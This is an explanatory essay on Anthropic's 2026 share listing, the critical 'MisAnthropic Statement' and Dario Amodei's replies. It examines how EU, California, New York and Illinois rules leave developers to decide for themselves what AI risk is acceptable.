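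The AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its filing warned investors of "existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI. Direct Message News' opinion piece *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) objects that securities law required Anthropic to warn the people buying shares, but nobody asked everyone else whether they accepted the risk.

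The day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself, while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of weakening its safety pledges, using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and lobbying for regulation that serves its interests. More than 1,000 people have signed, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks.

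Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that the signatories, who include safety researchers and people who want AI developed as fast as possible, rarely agree about AI. As background to the charges, Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. In February, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause on its own if safeguards were inadequate. The organisers also allege that the company tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York.

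The signatories object to who makes the decision, and they don't need technical expertise to do so, because anyone a catastrophe could harm has an interest in who accepts the risk. Their statement is not a technical test of Anthropic's models, as Exame observes, and it contains no estimate of the risk. A Nobel Prize in economics or physics doesn't make someone an authority on how likely a model is to escape control. Their objection would apply to other leading developers too, but they single out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safe one.

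Combs (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* that Anthropic did not immediately comment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered some similar criticisms in October. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei replied to Calvin with a list of decisions, including very strict biological filters, a delay to Mythos and support for California's safety law. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a good deal by making these choices, though he thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them.

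On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next leading model by at least six weeks, until January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that he considered six weeks substantial because leading US companies are often only a few months apart. This is some evidence that Anthropic will give up time for safety without a binding rule. The delay doesn't settle who should decide, because the company itself chose when to stop and for how long.

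Some of the risk also arises before release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays an Axios report that employees feared leaders would put profit ahead of safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when that was costly. The Hugging Face attack showed that the first point is correct, so a rule that covers only releases would leave the public exposed to models still inside the company.

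In the same November essay, Amodei called for a law that would let regulators block releases, training and internal use if they judged the risk unacceptable. This would take the final decision away from companies, including his own. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes Sacks, who opposes requiring such approval, describing Amodei's strategy as "regulatory capture", in which a company promotes strict rules that only it can easily meet. That is a real danger if compliance requires a large legal department. Legislators could reduce it by exempting small developers whose models are well below the dangerous thresholds.

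### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. Under the Code of Practice, a developer must set criteria for deciding whether each systemic risk is acceptable, and include a safety margin. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable under those criteria. Otherwise, it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

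The developer must also send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision. It must update the report if it has reason to think the justification no longer holds, and generally at least every six months for its most capable models. The developer still chooses the criterion for acceptable risk and makes the first judgement, but it has to defend both to a regulator.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, including for models they use internally, but it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Fines can reach $1 million for each violation of a developer's framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

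This arrangement may encourage vagueness, because a company risks very little by promising "appropriate" safeguards. A specific promise, such as keeping the chance of an extra ransomware attack below 25 percent a year, gives the state something to check. One of Calvin's criticisms is that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, with no binding provisions on internal use.

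New York's RAISE Act also relies mainly on disclosure. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argues that starting with such transparency laws is too slow if Amodei is right that very powerful AI is one or two years away. Amodei had defended the approach by arguing that detailed rules written too early could become "safety theater". His November proposal for mandatory testing and a power to block models goes much further.

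Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits. An outside auditor can find that a control wasn't running or that a company ignored its own procedures, which the public can't learn from a published framework. But an auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own policy can't object if the policy permits too much risk. Someone would still have to set a limit for the auditor to apply.

Federal law could override some of these state rules. According to Calvin, a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have replaced significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei's later proposal would give regulators the power to block models, but legislators would still have to define unacceptable risk. None of the 12 companies had defined it clearly in its own framework.
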